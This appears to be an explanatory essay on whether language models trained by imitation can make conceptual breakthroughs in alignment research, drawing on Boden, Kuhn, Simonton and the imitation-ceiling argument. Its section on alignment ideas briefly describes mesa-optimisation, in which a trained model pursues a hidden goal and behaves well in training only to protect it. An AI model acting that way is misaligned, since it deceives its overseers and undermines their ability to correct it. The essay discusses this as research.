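# Can AI systems trained to imitate make conceptual breakthroughs in alignment research?

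## The argument that imitators cannot supply new ideas

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. One much-discussed plan is to have AI do a large share of alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem and describes how such a plan might start. Developers would build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and would confirm that the agents are not pursuing a hidden objective.

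Some researchers think a system trained to imitate people can rearrange what people already know but won't come up with new ideas. They see this as a flaw in the plan to use such systems for alignment research, because new ideas may be what the field lacks.

### How developers make a language model

Developers collect a large body of text from web pages, books and articles, and train a model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *Intuitions on language models* (Jason Wei, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" as an example. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including "drink" and "study". Suppose the original text continued with "study" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.2. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 1.6 here and would be about 0.9 if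 the probability were 0.4. Training then adjusts the weights, which are the model's stored parameters, to make the probability of "study" a little higher next time. After trillions of such predictions, the developers have a base model. Training a system to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called imitation learning, and in this case the teachers are the people who wrote the text.

Wei argued that learning to predict the next word, given enough data, amounts to learning a huge number of tasks at once. Continuing a worked proof takes some algebra, for example, and continuing a murder mystery takes some idea of who did it.

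A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. So developers fine-tune it on labelled examples of instructions and good responses, anywhere from thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). The quantity that training pushes down is the same kind of penalty as before:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\Big]$$

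Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the response to it in the dataset $D$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the response's next token, given the question and the tokens before it. This training is still imitation, but now only of whoever supplied the responses in $D$.

With reinforcement learning, $y$ comes from the model instead. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the setup, in which the model writes a response, a reward signal scores it, and training raises the expected score, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. Nobody needs to have written a good answer beforehand. With human feedback, the score comes from a second model that developers fit to people's rankings of outputs. With "verifiable rewards", it comes from a checker that can reliably tell right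 answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or a test suite.

Training on human feedback perhaps doesn't take a model very far from its origins in imitation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts that stage at 100 million to 10 billion tokens, with far fewer steps than pre-training, and notes that developers typically add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. One can reasonably argue that the resulting chatbot is still an imitator, trained to behave well. But labs have since scaled up reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

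The last step is to turn the model into an agent. A program gives the model a task and some tools, runs the commands it writes, adds the results to the text it is reading (the context window), and calls it again. The weights normally stay fixed while the model works, so anything it finds out has to be stored in the context window or in files it can reread. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and writes up alignment experiments with little human help.

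### The two parts of alignment research

Much alignment research looks like ordinary experimental machine learning. The essay *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* gives the simple example of checking, in a test setting, whether a system trained with human feedback behaves as a given specification requires. This is empirical alignment research because experiments on existing models can test the result.

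The essay's contrasting example is working out what it would mean for the system to be aligned outside a suite of narrow experiments, and so whether it has the right objective. No test suite can settle that, because someone first has to say what the tests should measure. This is conceptual alignment research, which people judge mainly by argument. The essay expresses doubt that a partially aligned model could help much with it.

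In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the line in the same place. He counts research as conceptual if neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking involved. In the paper's online discussion, he accepts the odd consequence that Einstein's relativity, a major conceptual breakthrough, would not count as conceptual research because predictions and mathematics could test it.

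The terms "conceptual breakthrough" and "conceptual research" are easy to confuse. A conceptual breakthrough is a new concept or framing that lets people pose or solve problems they couldn't before. Conceptual research is research that is hard to check. Breakthroughs can occur both in conceptual research and in research that is easier to check, and the sceptical argument is stronger when it takes this into account.

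A commenter in the same discussion showed why with an example from biology. They had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to get back into cells after their release, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the two experiments would confirm both figures. The commenter argued that the faster measurement rested on the false assumption that the chemical clears the gap between cells sooner than cells reabsorb it. Suspecting this takes conceptual thinking, even in routine laboratory science. Carlsmith agreed that normal science is full of such thinking, but replied that experiments could still test the suspicion once someone had voiced it. Someone would still have to think of it first, and an AI that could not have new ideas would presumably be a poor experimenter too. The sceptic's worry therefore applies to empirical alignment research as well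 as to the more philosophical kind.

### The argument in four premises

Put formally, the sceptical case runs like this:

1. Today's models are imitators.
2. An imitator can only recombine what it imitated.
3. Conceptual breakthroughs are not recombination.
4. Alignment needs conceptual breakthroughs.

Therefore AI cannot do the part of alignment research that matters most.

Recombination here means joining existing ideas into a new one without changing the concepts they are stated in. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "breakthrough" means the same thing in the third and fourth. Few people defend all four premises this bluntly, and writers more often hold one or two of them.

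Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, comes close to asserting the second premise. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that these networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, a complaint he traces to a paper he wrote in 1998. His claim is about errors on unfamiliar problems, so it supports the premise only if a breakthrough counts as an unfamiliar problem. Jon Udell, in a passage posted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), also did not expect language models to produce genuinely novel ideas. He was cheerful about this because, on his view, such ideas are very rare and most creative acts recombine known ones. Udell's position is consistent with the second premise but considerably weakens the third.

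RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) gives the best short defence of the third premise. It grants that AI had already made huge breakthroughs in applied science, most famously with the protein-folding system AlphaFold, but classes them as computational, meaning that a machine worked through very hard but well-understood problems. A conceptual discovery is an idea that someone can explain in words and others can build on, like natural selection or the curvature of spacetime. As of June 2025, the commentary's author had found no example of a language model producing one.

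In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith hedges the fourth premise, accepting that success at alignment may require a lot of conceptual research. The argument needs a stronger claim than "may", and hard-to-check research is not necessarily a breakthrough, so anyone who wants the full premise has to argue for it separately.

The next sections test these premises. Refuting any one of them would defeat the argument, but it would not show that AI can make conceptual breakthroughs, because models might be bad at new ideas for reasons unrelated to imitation.

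### The 2025 dispute over whether it had ever happened

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cares about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", despite having memorized more than any human could. Wyeth called this a crux, meaning that a counterexample ought to change his mind, which made the disagreement unusually testable.

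Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, responded by asking readers of the forum LessWrong for counterexamples. Demski had heard one second-hand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis asked a language model for help, and it plausibly explained the problem and proposed a modified setup that worked. The chemist assumed the fix had come from something online, but searched repeatedly and could not find it. Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that models could do this, because learning to predict text might build a picture of the world that contains facts no single text states.

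The replies offered better-documented cases, and each came with a problem:

- The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro had produced a remarkable idea about why engineered immune cells tire out when they fight tumours. Commenters noted that Unutmaz was an OpenAI enthusiast and early tester, and asked whether the idea had actually worked.
- Google's "AI co-scientist" gave a team studying drug-resistant bacteria five hypotheses, one of which matched the team's own unpublished answer. A commenter then turned up an article according to which the team had published a related finding and fed it to the system.
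- In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model wrote millions of programs inside an evolutionary search, and a few of them constructed a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions (a cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line). This one was objectively correct and hard to reproduce. It was also, by the admission of the person who proposed it, not a hugely important problem.
- A mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez credited language models with an interesting conjecture and with a cleaner proof of it than the human one. The humans had proved it first, and had picked the good proof out of a pile of bad ones.

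The last case is the most interesting because it is evidence against the sceptic's argument. As one commenter observed, the models in that project seemed to have enough ideas but were poor at telling the good ones from the bad. If that is typical, the second premise is wrong about what the models lack. Wyeth said that the paper changed his view slightly.

Another participant thought the question was badly posed, because even a random-word generator will eventually produce an insight, and that we should ask instead whether models have insights at anything like the rate of human scientists. That objection seems right to me, and it applies to anecdotes of every kind, including the chemist's. Demski replied that Wyeth had made the stronger claim that models have had no insights at all, so a single good case would count against it.

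By September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had published a proof in which OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied a key step, after about half an hour of wrong attempts and corrections. Wyeth wrote that the situation was now "a lot less clear" and that this might be the last time he could reasonably defend the claim. Wyeth became less impressed again after a human found a better trick than GPT-5's. Later that autumn he listed why reports of AI proving open conjectures had disappointed him so far. Either the model had only enumerated cases or improved a bound, an expert had steered it so closely that credit was unclear, the result was not new, or nobody cared about the result.

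The list was soon outdated. Wyeth had said in the original thread that proving any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed it for that purpose. In 2026, AI systems repeatedly proved such conjectures, including the fifty-year-old cycle double cover conjecture. The evaluation group METR found in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimizations showed no dramatic change. Wyeth lost a bet on the pace of AI progress and now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not.

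Other sceptics had used a different test from the start. One of them told Wyeth in 2025 that models might well become useful for proving or disproving a given conjecture and still never come up with new mathematical concepts. Some people who expect very fast progress still draw a similar distinction. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its author's odds of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but the big near-term gains it describes are in software tasks that are easy to check and "don't require that much novel ideation".

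## What separates a conceptual breakthrough from recombination

Sceptics who accept that models can prove conjectures, but doubt that they can invent concepts, need a way to tell a new concept from a clever use of old ones. Special relativity is a favourite test case. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) sets out the objection that language models recombine their training material, whereas relativity meant abandoning the concepts physicists had in 1905. But the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Scientific Creativity* (2021), lists special relativity among the discoveries that combine existing ideas. Both sides can be right about the physics because they use "recombination" in different senses. In Simonton's sense, at least some breakthroughs are recombination.

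### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Most of this literature uses distinctions from the philosopher Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she explains that an idea can be new to the person who has it or new to history. A child who works out unaided that the odd numbers add up to squares has had a personally new idea, although the ancient Greeks knew it. Alignment needs ideas that are new to history. Boden thinks a theory of creativity should explain the personal kind, because every historically new idea is also new to the person who had it. Even personal novelty is hard to establish for a language model, because the idea may have been in its training text.

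She then distinguishes three ways of getting a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory of molecules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have described benzene as a ring. Kekulé changed that rule by joining the ends of the string, which made the field of aromatic chemistry possible.

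The BACON family of programs is an example of exploration by a machine. From the 1970s on, these programs rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the experimental data of earlier centuries. But the programmers had told BACON to look for mathematical relationships, and to try the simplest first. Boden notes that one might say the real breakthrough of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all. Many people have a similar complaint about language models, which mostly answer questions that somebody else has posed.

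Boden does not rule out transformation by machines. Evolutionary programs can rewrite their own rules, and one by the artist Karl Sims produced pictures with no visible resemblance to their predecessors. It changed so much that it could never keep to a style for long enough to explore it. A University of Sussex team trying to evolve oscillator circuits in real hardware instead got a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Breaking rules therefore seems easy, and the hard part is making a change that people will want to keep.

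Her most surprising claim is that combination is the hardest of the three for a computer. A program can join concepts "until kingdom come", but discarding the dull combinations takes extensive knowledge of the world, which no program had in 2009. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge from text, but it is less clear whether they can also discard the dull combinations. The mathematicians in the 2025 dispute faced the problem she described when they had to pick a good proof out of many bad ones.

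### Searching inside the rules and searching over them

Boden admits that exploring and transforming have no clear boundary, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that the old rules did not. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make the distinction exact in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). His framework has four main parts:

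- $U$, the universe of all possible concepts
- $R$, the rules that say which concepts belong to the field, so that the field's conceptual space is $C = \{c \in U : R \text{ accepts } c\}$
- $T$, the technique that a particular thinker uses to get from one concept to the next
- $E$, the standards by which people judge whether a concept is any good

Separating $R$ from $T$ allows for a case that Boden's version could not describe. Write $\text{reach}(R,T,E)$ for every concept the thinker can get to, starting from a blank page. Then there may be some valuable $c$ with

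$$c \in C \quad \text{but} \quad c \notin \text{reach}(R,T,E).$$

A field's rules can allow an idea that a particular thinker will never find. Wiggins gives the example of an expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. They follow the same rules, but only the organist has the technique to get a convincing result. A better technique ($T$) can therefore bring new ideas within reach without changing the framework.

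Boden's "transformation" means changing $R$. Wiggins points out that rules are themselves expressions in some language, so a thinker can search through possible sets of rules, with a technique and standards for that search too. Transformation is then exploration one level up. The benzene ring lies outside the space of molecules that "chains only" permits, but "chains only" and "chains or rings" are close neighbours in the space of theories about molecules. Chemists also judged both theories by the same standard, which was how well they explained the data. Conceptual alignment research may not have this advantage, since researchers there often disagree about $E$ itself.

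Boden was not persuaded that this removes her distinction. In exploration none of the original rules change, she replied, and in transformation some do. That's true, but it doesn't help the sceptic much. If "outside the conceptual space" depends on the level at which one describes the search, the phrase cannot by itself tell us what a machine is unable to reach. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) even turns the two-level search into a procedure for language models. Normally a model looks for a solution $s$ to a problem $P$, given some fixed requirements $H$ and some changeable assumptions $R$. The procedure splits this into two steps:

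$$p_\theta(s \mid P,H,R) \;\Longrightarrow\; p_\theta(R' \mid P,H,R)\; p_\theta(s \mid P,H,R').$$

The model first proposes different assumptions $R'$ and then solves the problem under them, keeping only changes that leave the original task intact and lead to a really different region of solutions. So a model can try to search over assumptions, though it might still propose bad ones.

Wiggins adds that a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules to transform them. Without that awareness, a success is only a happy accident, which would presumably include the Sussex radio. He also denies that transformation is always the greater achievement, because changing the rules might add only one dull concept, while searching within the old rules might find something valuable that everyone else had missed.

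### Kuhn on puzzles and changes of framework

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, drew a similar contrast for whole fields. In ordinary periods, the scientists in a field share a framework, or paradigm, which includes theories, instruments and admired examples of solved problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists use those examples to find new problems, work out how to attack them, and judge whether a solution is good.

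In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn called research in such periods puzzle-solving. The solver can assume that a solution exists, and often knows roughly what it will be. For example, Newton's theory implied that there was a gravitational constant, but a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could measure it. Kuhn did not mean "puzzle-solving" as an insult. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on puzzles Newton had left behind.

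A scientific revolution happens when persistent anomalies destroy a field's confidence in its framework and the field adopts another. The new framework may fail to explain things that the old one explained, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Kuhn-loss". This is one reason to doubt that science grows only by adding to what it already has.

Kuhn's treatment of relativity partly explains why people disagree about whether it was a breakthrough or a recombination. Students learn that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds. Kuhn thought this derivation showed only that the equations look the same, since Newton's mass is always conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. He regarded relativity as an especially clear revolution because it introduced no additional objects or concepts. Einstein kept the words "space", "time" and "mass" and changed what they meant.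 People who list the theory's ingredients will therefore find much less that is new than people who check what its terms mean.

How can such a change rewrite so much physics? Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, offer a simple model. They draw a field as a network in which each rule points to the assumptions it depends on, and score an assumption by counting the rules that depend on it. The highest score always belongs to an axiom, since anything that depends on a rule also depends on whatever lies beneath the rule. When physicists accepted that the speed of light is constant and gave up absolute time, the old formula for momentum, $p = mv$, had to become

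$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so it is not much of a discovery about science. The score measures only how much a change would disturb, so someone who wrongly denied the conservation of energy would score very well.

### Ideas as variation and selection

Another tradition focuses less on rules and more on trial and error. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that new ideas come from "blind variation and selective retention". The thinker produces many candidates without knowing which will work and keeps the ones that do. Variation can be blind in this sense without being random, a point on which Simonton corrects his earlier work in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022). For example, when James Watson was fitting together models of the bases in DNA, he knew that one of four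 arrangements had to work, but not which.

Simonton turns this into a formula for how creative an idea is for the person who has it:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the initial probability of the idea, close to 1 if it comes to mind at once, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An unlikely and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch might have $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, which gives a creativity score of about 0.41. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula scores zero, because the solver already knew the formula would work.

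Robert Sternberg, one of the theory's harsh critics, called it a "conventional religious faith". Simonton concedes that it can look like a tautology, since it follows from his definition of creativity, but he maintains that it makes predictions that could fail. The theory is useful here because it puts so few conditions on where candidate ideas come from. Simonton lists nearly twenty sources, including analogy, daydreaming and tinkering, and says none of them works all the time. There seems to be no reason an imitator could not be another. Training on human text pushes a model towards likely continuations, and so towards a high $p$. But if a model produces a good idea once in ten thousand attempts, somebody who can make ten thousand attempts and recognise a good idea will probably get one.

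Simonton also believes that the candidates are always combinations. In *Scientific Creativity* he cites a study by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who analysed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions and found that every one was a combination of earlier ideas. Cognitive scientists typically model creativity as combining or associating stored information, according to *From Something Old to Something New* (2022).

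The category fits all two hundred of the two hundred cases, which is perhaps a reason for concern, because a category that excludes nothing cannot distinguish breakthroughs from anything else.

### The two meanings of recombination

In the weak sense, an idea is a recombination if its parts are earlier ideas. All of Thagard's cases meet this definition, so breakthroughs are recombinations and the sceptic's third premise is false. Darwin and Einstein also only recombined ideas in this sense, so it is no criticism of imitators to say that they can only recombine.

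Recombination in the strong sense, the one the sceptic's argument began with, leaves the concepts themselves unchanged, so the result stays inside a fixed conceptual space. In this sense, the third premise is true more or less by definition. But the second premise, that an imitator can only recombine what it imitated, becomes the bold claim that learning to predict human text confines a neural network to the concepts people already have. Showing that models build their answers from familiar parts does not establish this claim, because it only shows that they recombine in the weak sense.

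Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, come closest to supplying the missing argument. They accept that agents based on language models can combine and explore, citing a new physics formula from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an example, but deny that agents can transform. They argue that an agent chooses each step by predicting a likely continuation, so it follows the rules it has learned for the field. Letting it write its own tools doesn't help, they argue, because the tools come from the same model of human language. In their view, a transformation would need abduction, the invention of a new law to fit the evidence, whereas today's models mostly manage induction and deduction. They make an exception for fine-tuning that pushes a model away from what it learned from people.

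The step from "a probabilistic model of human language" to "cannot go beyond existing concepts" is weak. Human language can express ideas that nobody has had yet. Kekulé used existing language to propose that benzene is a ring. And since a language model gives some probability to every possible next token, it gives some probability to a statement of any theory that fits in its output. That probability may be hopelessly small, but experiments could help determine how small. The training text also covers several conceptual frameworks, including Newton's and Einstein's physics and Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, along with many accounts of how people got from one to the other.

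Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves say that testing for transformational creativity is an open problem and may be unsolvable. In one proposed test, a system receives examples in a space with some number of dimensions and must extend them into a space with one more. But to design such a test for a real science, someone must already have thought of the extra dimension, which was the creative part. This makes the strong premise hard to support or refute by experiment.

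None of this shows that machines can invent concepts. Researchers have been working since the 1970s on how a machine could change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who helped build the first robot scientist, describes this problem as unresolved.

### A three-grade scale

Because "recombination" covers too much in one sense and assumes too much in the other, it helps to grade new ideas more finely:

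1. A new result by known means.
2. A known tool or idea carried to a field where nobody had used it.
3. A new concept, or a new meaning for an old one, that others go on to use.

Measuring the gravitational constant is grade 1, even though it took a century. Don Swanson's work in the 1980s, which King describes, is a good example of grade 2. Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood thickness with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly. He changed none of the concepts involved. In Wiggins's terms, grade 1 changes neither $R$ nor $T$, grade 2 mostly improves somebody's $T$, and grade 3 changes $R$.

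Grade 3 includes the condition about use because anybody can coin a word. Kuhn illustrates this with Robert Boyle, whom chemistry textbooks credit with defining the chemical element. Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn thinks a definition has little content until people connect it to other concepts and to what they do in the laboratory.

The grades measure the kind of novelty, not its importance or difficulty. Boden remarks that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

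RAND's commentary gave **natural selection** as a model case of a conceptual discovery. Its parts were all available in 1838, when Darwin read Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply. He knew that breeders could reshape pigeons by choosing which ones to mate, and geologists had already argued that the Earth was very old. Natural selection deserves grade 3 because it let biologists explain without a designer why organisms suit their surroundings, and they have built on it ever since. It could also be called a grade 2 transfer, since Malthus was writing about human societies, but a transfer that ends in a new concept should get the higher grade. Kuhn gives a similar account of John Dalton, who brought questions and concepts from physics and meteorology into chemistry and left chemists asking new questions about old data.

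Chinese mathematicians were solving sets of equations with rectangular arrays of numbers some two thousand years ago. In 1858 Arthur Cayley treated the whole array, or matrix, as a single object that one can add and multiply. That looks like grade 3, though a contemporary could reasonably have dismissed it as tidy notation. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who did not know about matrices, worked out their multiplication rule while trying to describe atoms, and Max Born recognised it as the existing rule. Its use in atomic physics was new, which makes that step grade 2 as mathematics, although the resulting theory was grade 3 as physics.

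**Special relativity.** Before Einstein's 1905 paper, Hendrik Lorentz had published the central equations and Henri Poincaré had discussed how to synchronise clocks with light signals. The paper might get grade 1 for its equations alone. It gets grade 3 because Einstein gave up the idea that two distant events are simultaneous for everybody, and physicists have used "time" in the new sense since then. Without the words "or a new meaning for an old one", the scale would have graded the sceptics' favourite example too low.

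### Three ideas from alignment

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They borrowed self-play from programs that learned Go by playing against themselves, and they also drew on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited time can settle the problems in a class called NP by reading a single written proof. If the same judge watches two perfect debaters, they can settle the problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. Debate is a very good example of grade 2. Other researchers have widely adopted it as a method, but the concepts it relies on mostly existed already.

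*Mesa-optimisation* is harder to grade. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a situation in which training, which searches for a model that scores well, finds a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Both this comparison and an earlier name, "optimization daemons", already existed. But Hubinger and colleagues separated the problem of choosing the right training objective from the problem of getting a model to adopt it, and described how a model might behave well in training only to protect a different goal. Researchers now design experiments around those distinctions. That makes it grade 3, by the same reasoning as for natural selection, though a critic could argue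 that it only gives a biological analogy better labels.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, could be grade 2 or grade 3. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it gives no guidance on how confident to be in an unproved conjecture. Garrabrant's team imagined a market in mathematical statements, where prices represent degrees of belief. The prices are reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Philosophers and mathematicians had been using bets to justify the laws of probability since the 1920s, which suggests grade 2. The new criterion is a concept in its own right, and the team proved that it has many attractive properties, which suggests grade 3. But most of the people who have used it belong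 to the small community that studies idealised reasoners, and the scale has no threshold for how many users are enough.

Three hand-picked ideas cannot show what is typical of the field, but it is striking that each draws so visibly on earlier ideas, and that the one with the clearest verdict is a transfer. A system limited to grade 2 could, in principle, have proposed debate. Sceptics who claim that such a system would be no use for conceptual work therefore have to argue that most of the ideas alignment still lacks are grade 3.

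Ideas are also harder to grade in a young field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Kuhn, competing schools in an immature science disagree about procedures, theories and even metaphysics. Alignment looks a bit like this. Changing a field's rules is a clear achievement only when the field has agreed on some. Where it hasn't, new concepts are easy to produce, and it may take years to find out which ones matter.

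### Why hindsight moves the grades

Past breakthroughs tend to look more cumulative than they were, because once everybody has a concept, it is hard to remember that people once could not ask the questions it makes possible. Kuhn blames textbooks, which present earlier scientists as if they had been working on today's problems, but scientists also do this in their own accounts. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. All three suggest that he was interested early on in the proportions in which chemicals combine, but that problem seems to have occurred to him only along with its solution. Newton credited Galileo with showing how a constant force of gravity makes things fall, although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces.

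Hindsight can also raise an idea's rating. Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors to wash their hands and, as Boden recounts, was reviled for it. Anyone who judged his idea by its use during his lifetime would have rated it poorly.

Both effects currently work against AI. Others have not had time to adopt a concept that a model proposed last month, so it cannot yet earn grade 3, however good it is. Critics also look hard for precursors, as a commenter did for the bacteria hypothesis from Google's "AI co-scientist". That check was fair, but an equally determined search would find Malthus and the pigeon breeders behind Darwin's theory of natural selection. For a fair comparison, critics would have to search just as hard for precursors to human ideas of the same age.

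## Whether an imitator can know more than its teachers

Nobody knows how to measure whether a network has formed concepts that people don't have, so it is hard to test whether imitation confines it to existing ones. It is easier to test the related claim that a model trained to predict human text can't do better than the people who wrote it. This claim has been proved under certain assumptions, but several of them don't hold for language models, and researchers have measured what happens when they fail.

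### The ceiling argument

Suppose $k$ teachers wrote the training text. Given the same text so far, $x$, teacher $i$ continues with $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. If each teacher is equally likely to have written any given passage, the training data follow the average

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

For a model $q$, the expected value of the logarithmic penalty used in training splits into two parts:

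$$-\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x) \;=\; H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, q).$$

The expected loss in imitation training has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the teachers' text, which training cannot change. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teachers' average. It is zero only when the two match, so a perfect imitator reproduces that average.

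Now give every answer a score, and write $R(f)$ for the expected score of someone who answers according to $f$. The expected score of an average is the average of the expected scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

If three teachers get 50%, 60% and 90% of questions right, a perfect imitator of all three gets about 67%. More data would not help, because the proof in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any function.

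Some sceptics go much further. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) claims that a language model's novelty cannot go beyond interpolation within the "convex hull" of its training text, meaning the set of points one can reach by averaging. This is rather vague as a claim about text, because it isn't obvious what it means to average two sentences. But it is exactly right for probabilities in the idealised setting above, since $\bar f$ is an average of the $f_i$.

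The theorem assumes that all the teachers face the same questions and are equally likely to answer each one. It also assumes that later questions are of the same kind, and that developers sample answers directly from the probabilities the model learned. Applying it to people also requires assuming that a person's ability is the same thing as $f_i$, the rule linking the text so far to what they write next.

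### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, disputed the assumption about ability in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. The page's author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that has read only "8633" has to factorise the number to predict what comes next, which the page's author never had to do.

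Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper reports numbers that the experiment determined, and may not have been able to guess them in advance. Yudkowsky also pointed out that making an error is easier than predicting which error somebody else will make. For text like this, matching $\bar f$ perfectly would take more skill than any of its writers had, so training doesn't stop rewarding improvement at human level.

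That doesn't mean a model will improve past human level. A model would also lower its penalty by cracking encrypted text, but no model learns to do this, because it can reduce the penalty much more easily in other ways. One commenter accused Yudkowsky of defending a modest claim about the training task while promoting a stronger one about what the systems are. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading of the disputed passage, in which the training task, like practically all tasks, leaves room to improve beyond human ability. This modest claim still refutes the simplest form of the ceiling argument, that human text can teach only human-level ability.

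*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) makes a related point more formally by showing that a model trained to predict data can end up as a more complex program than the one that produced the data. The list of primes illustrates this, since factorising is more complicated than multiplying. In classical information theory, processing data by a fixed procedure can't add information to it, but Kolter and Wilson argue that this is misleading for a learner with limited computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, counts the structure that such a learner can extract and leaves out whatever looks random to it. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, for example, they will look like noise to the model and it will learn nothing from them.

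One might also object that people learn by prediction. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) cites the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, learning by prediction doesn't by itself prevent a learner from forming new concepts. But the brain makes predictions about the world, while a base model mostly predicts what people wrote, and the sceptic can reasonably say that this is the difference that matters.

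### Averaging away the teachers' errors

Developers do not have to sample directly from the learned probabilities. They usually set a "temperature" $\tau$, which changes them to

$$q_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\bar f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar f(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer even more likely, so sampling becomes, in effect, a majority vote among the model's teachers. For example, an answer with probability 2/3, competing against one with probability 1/3, rises to 80% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 99.9% at $\tau = 0.1$.

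Suppose three chess players each choose between a good move and a bad one, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

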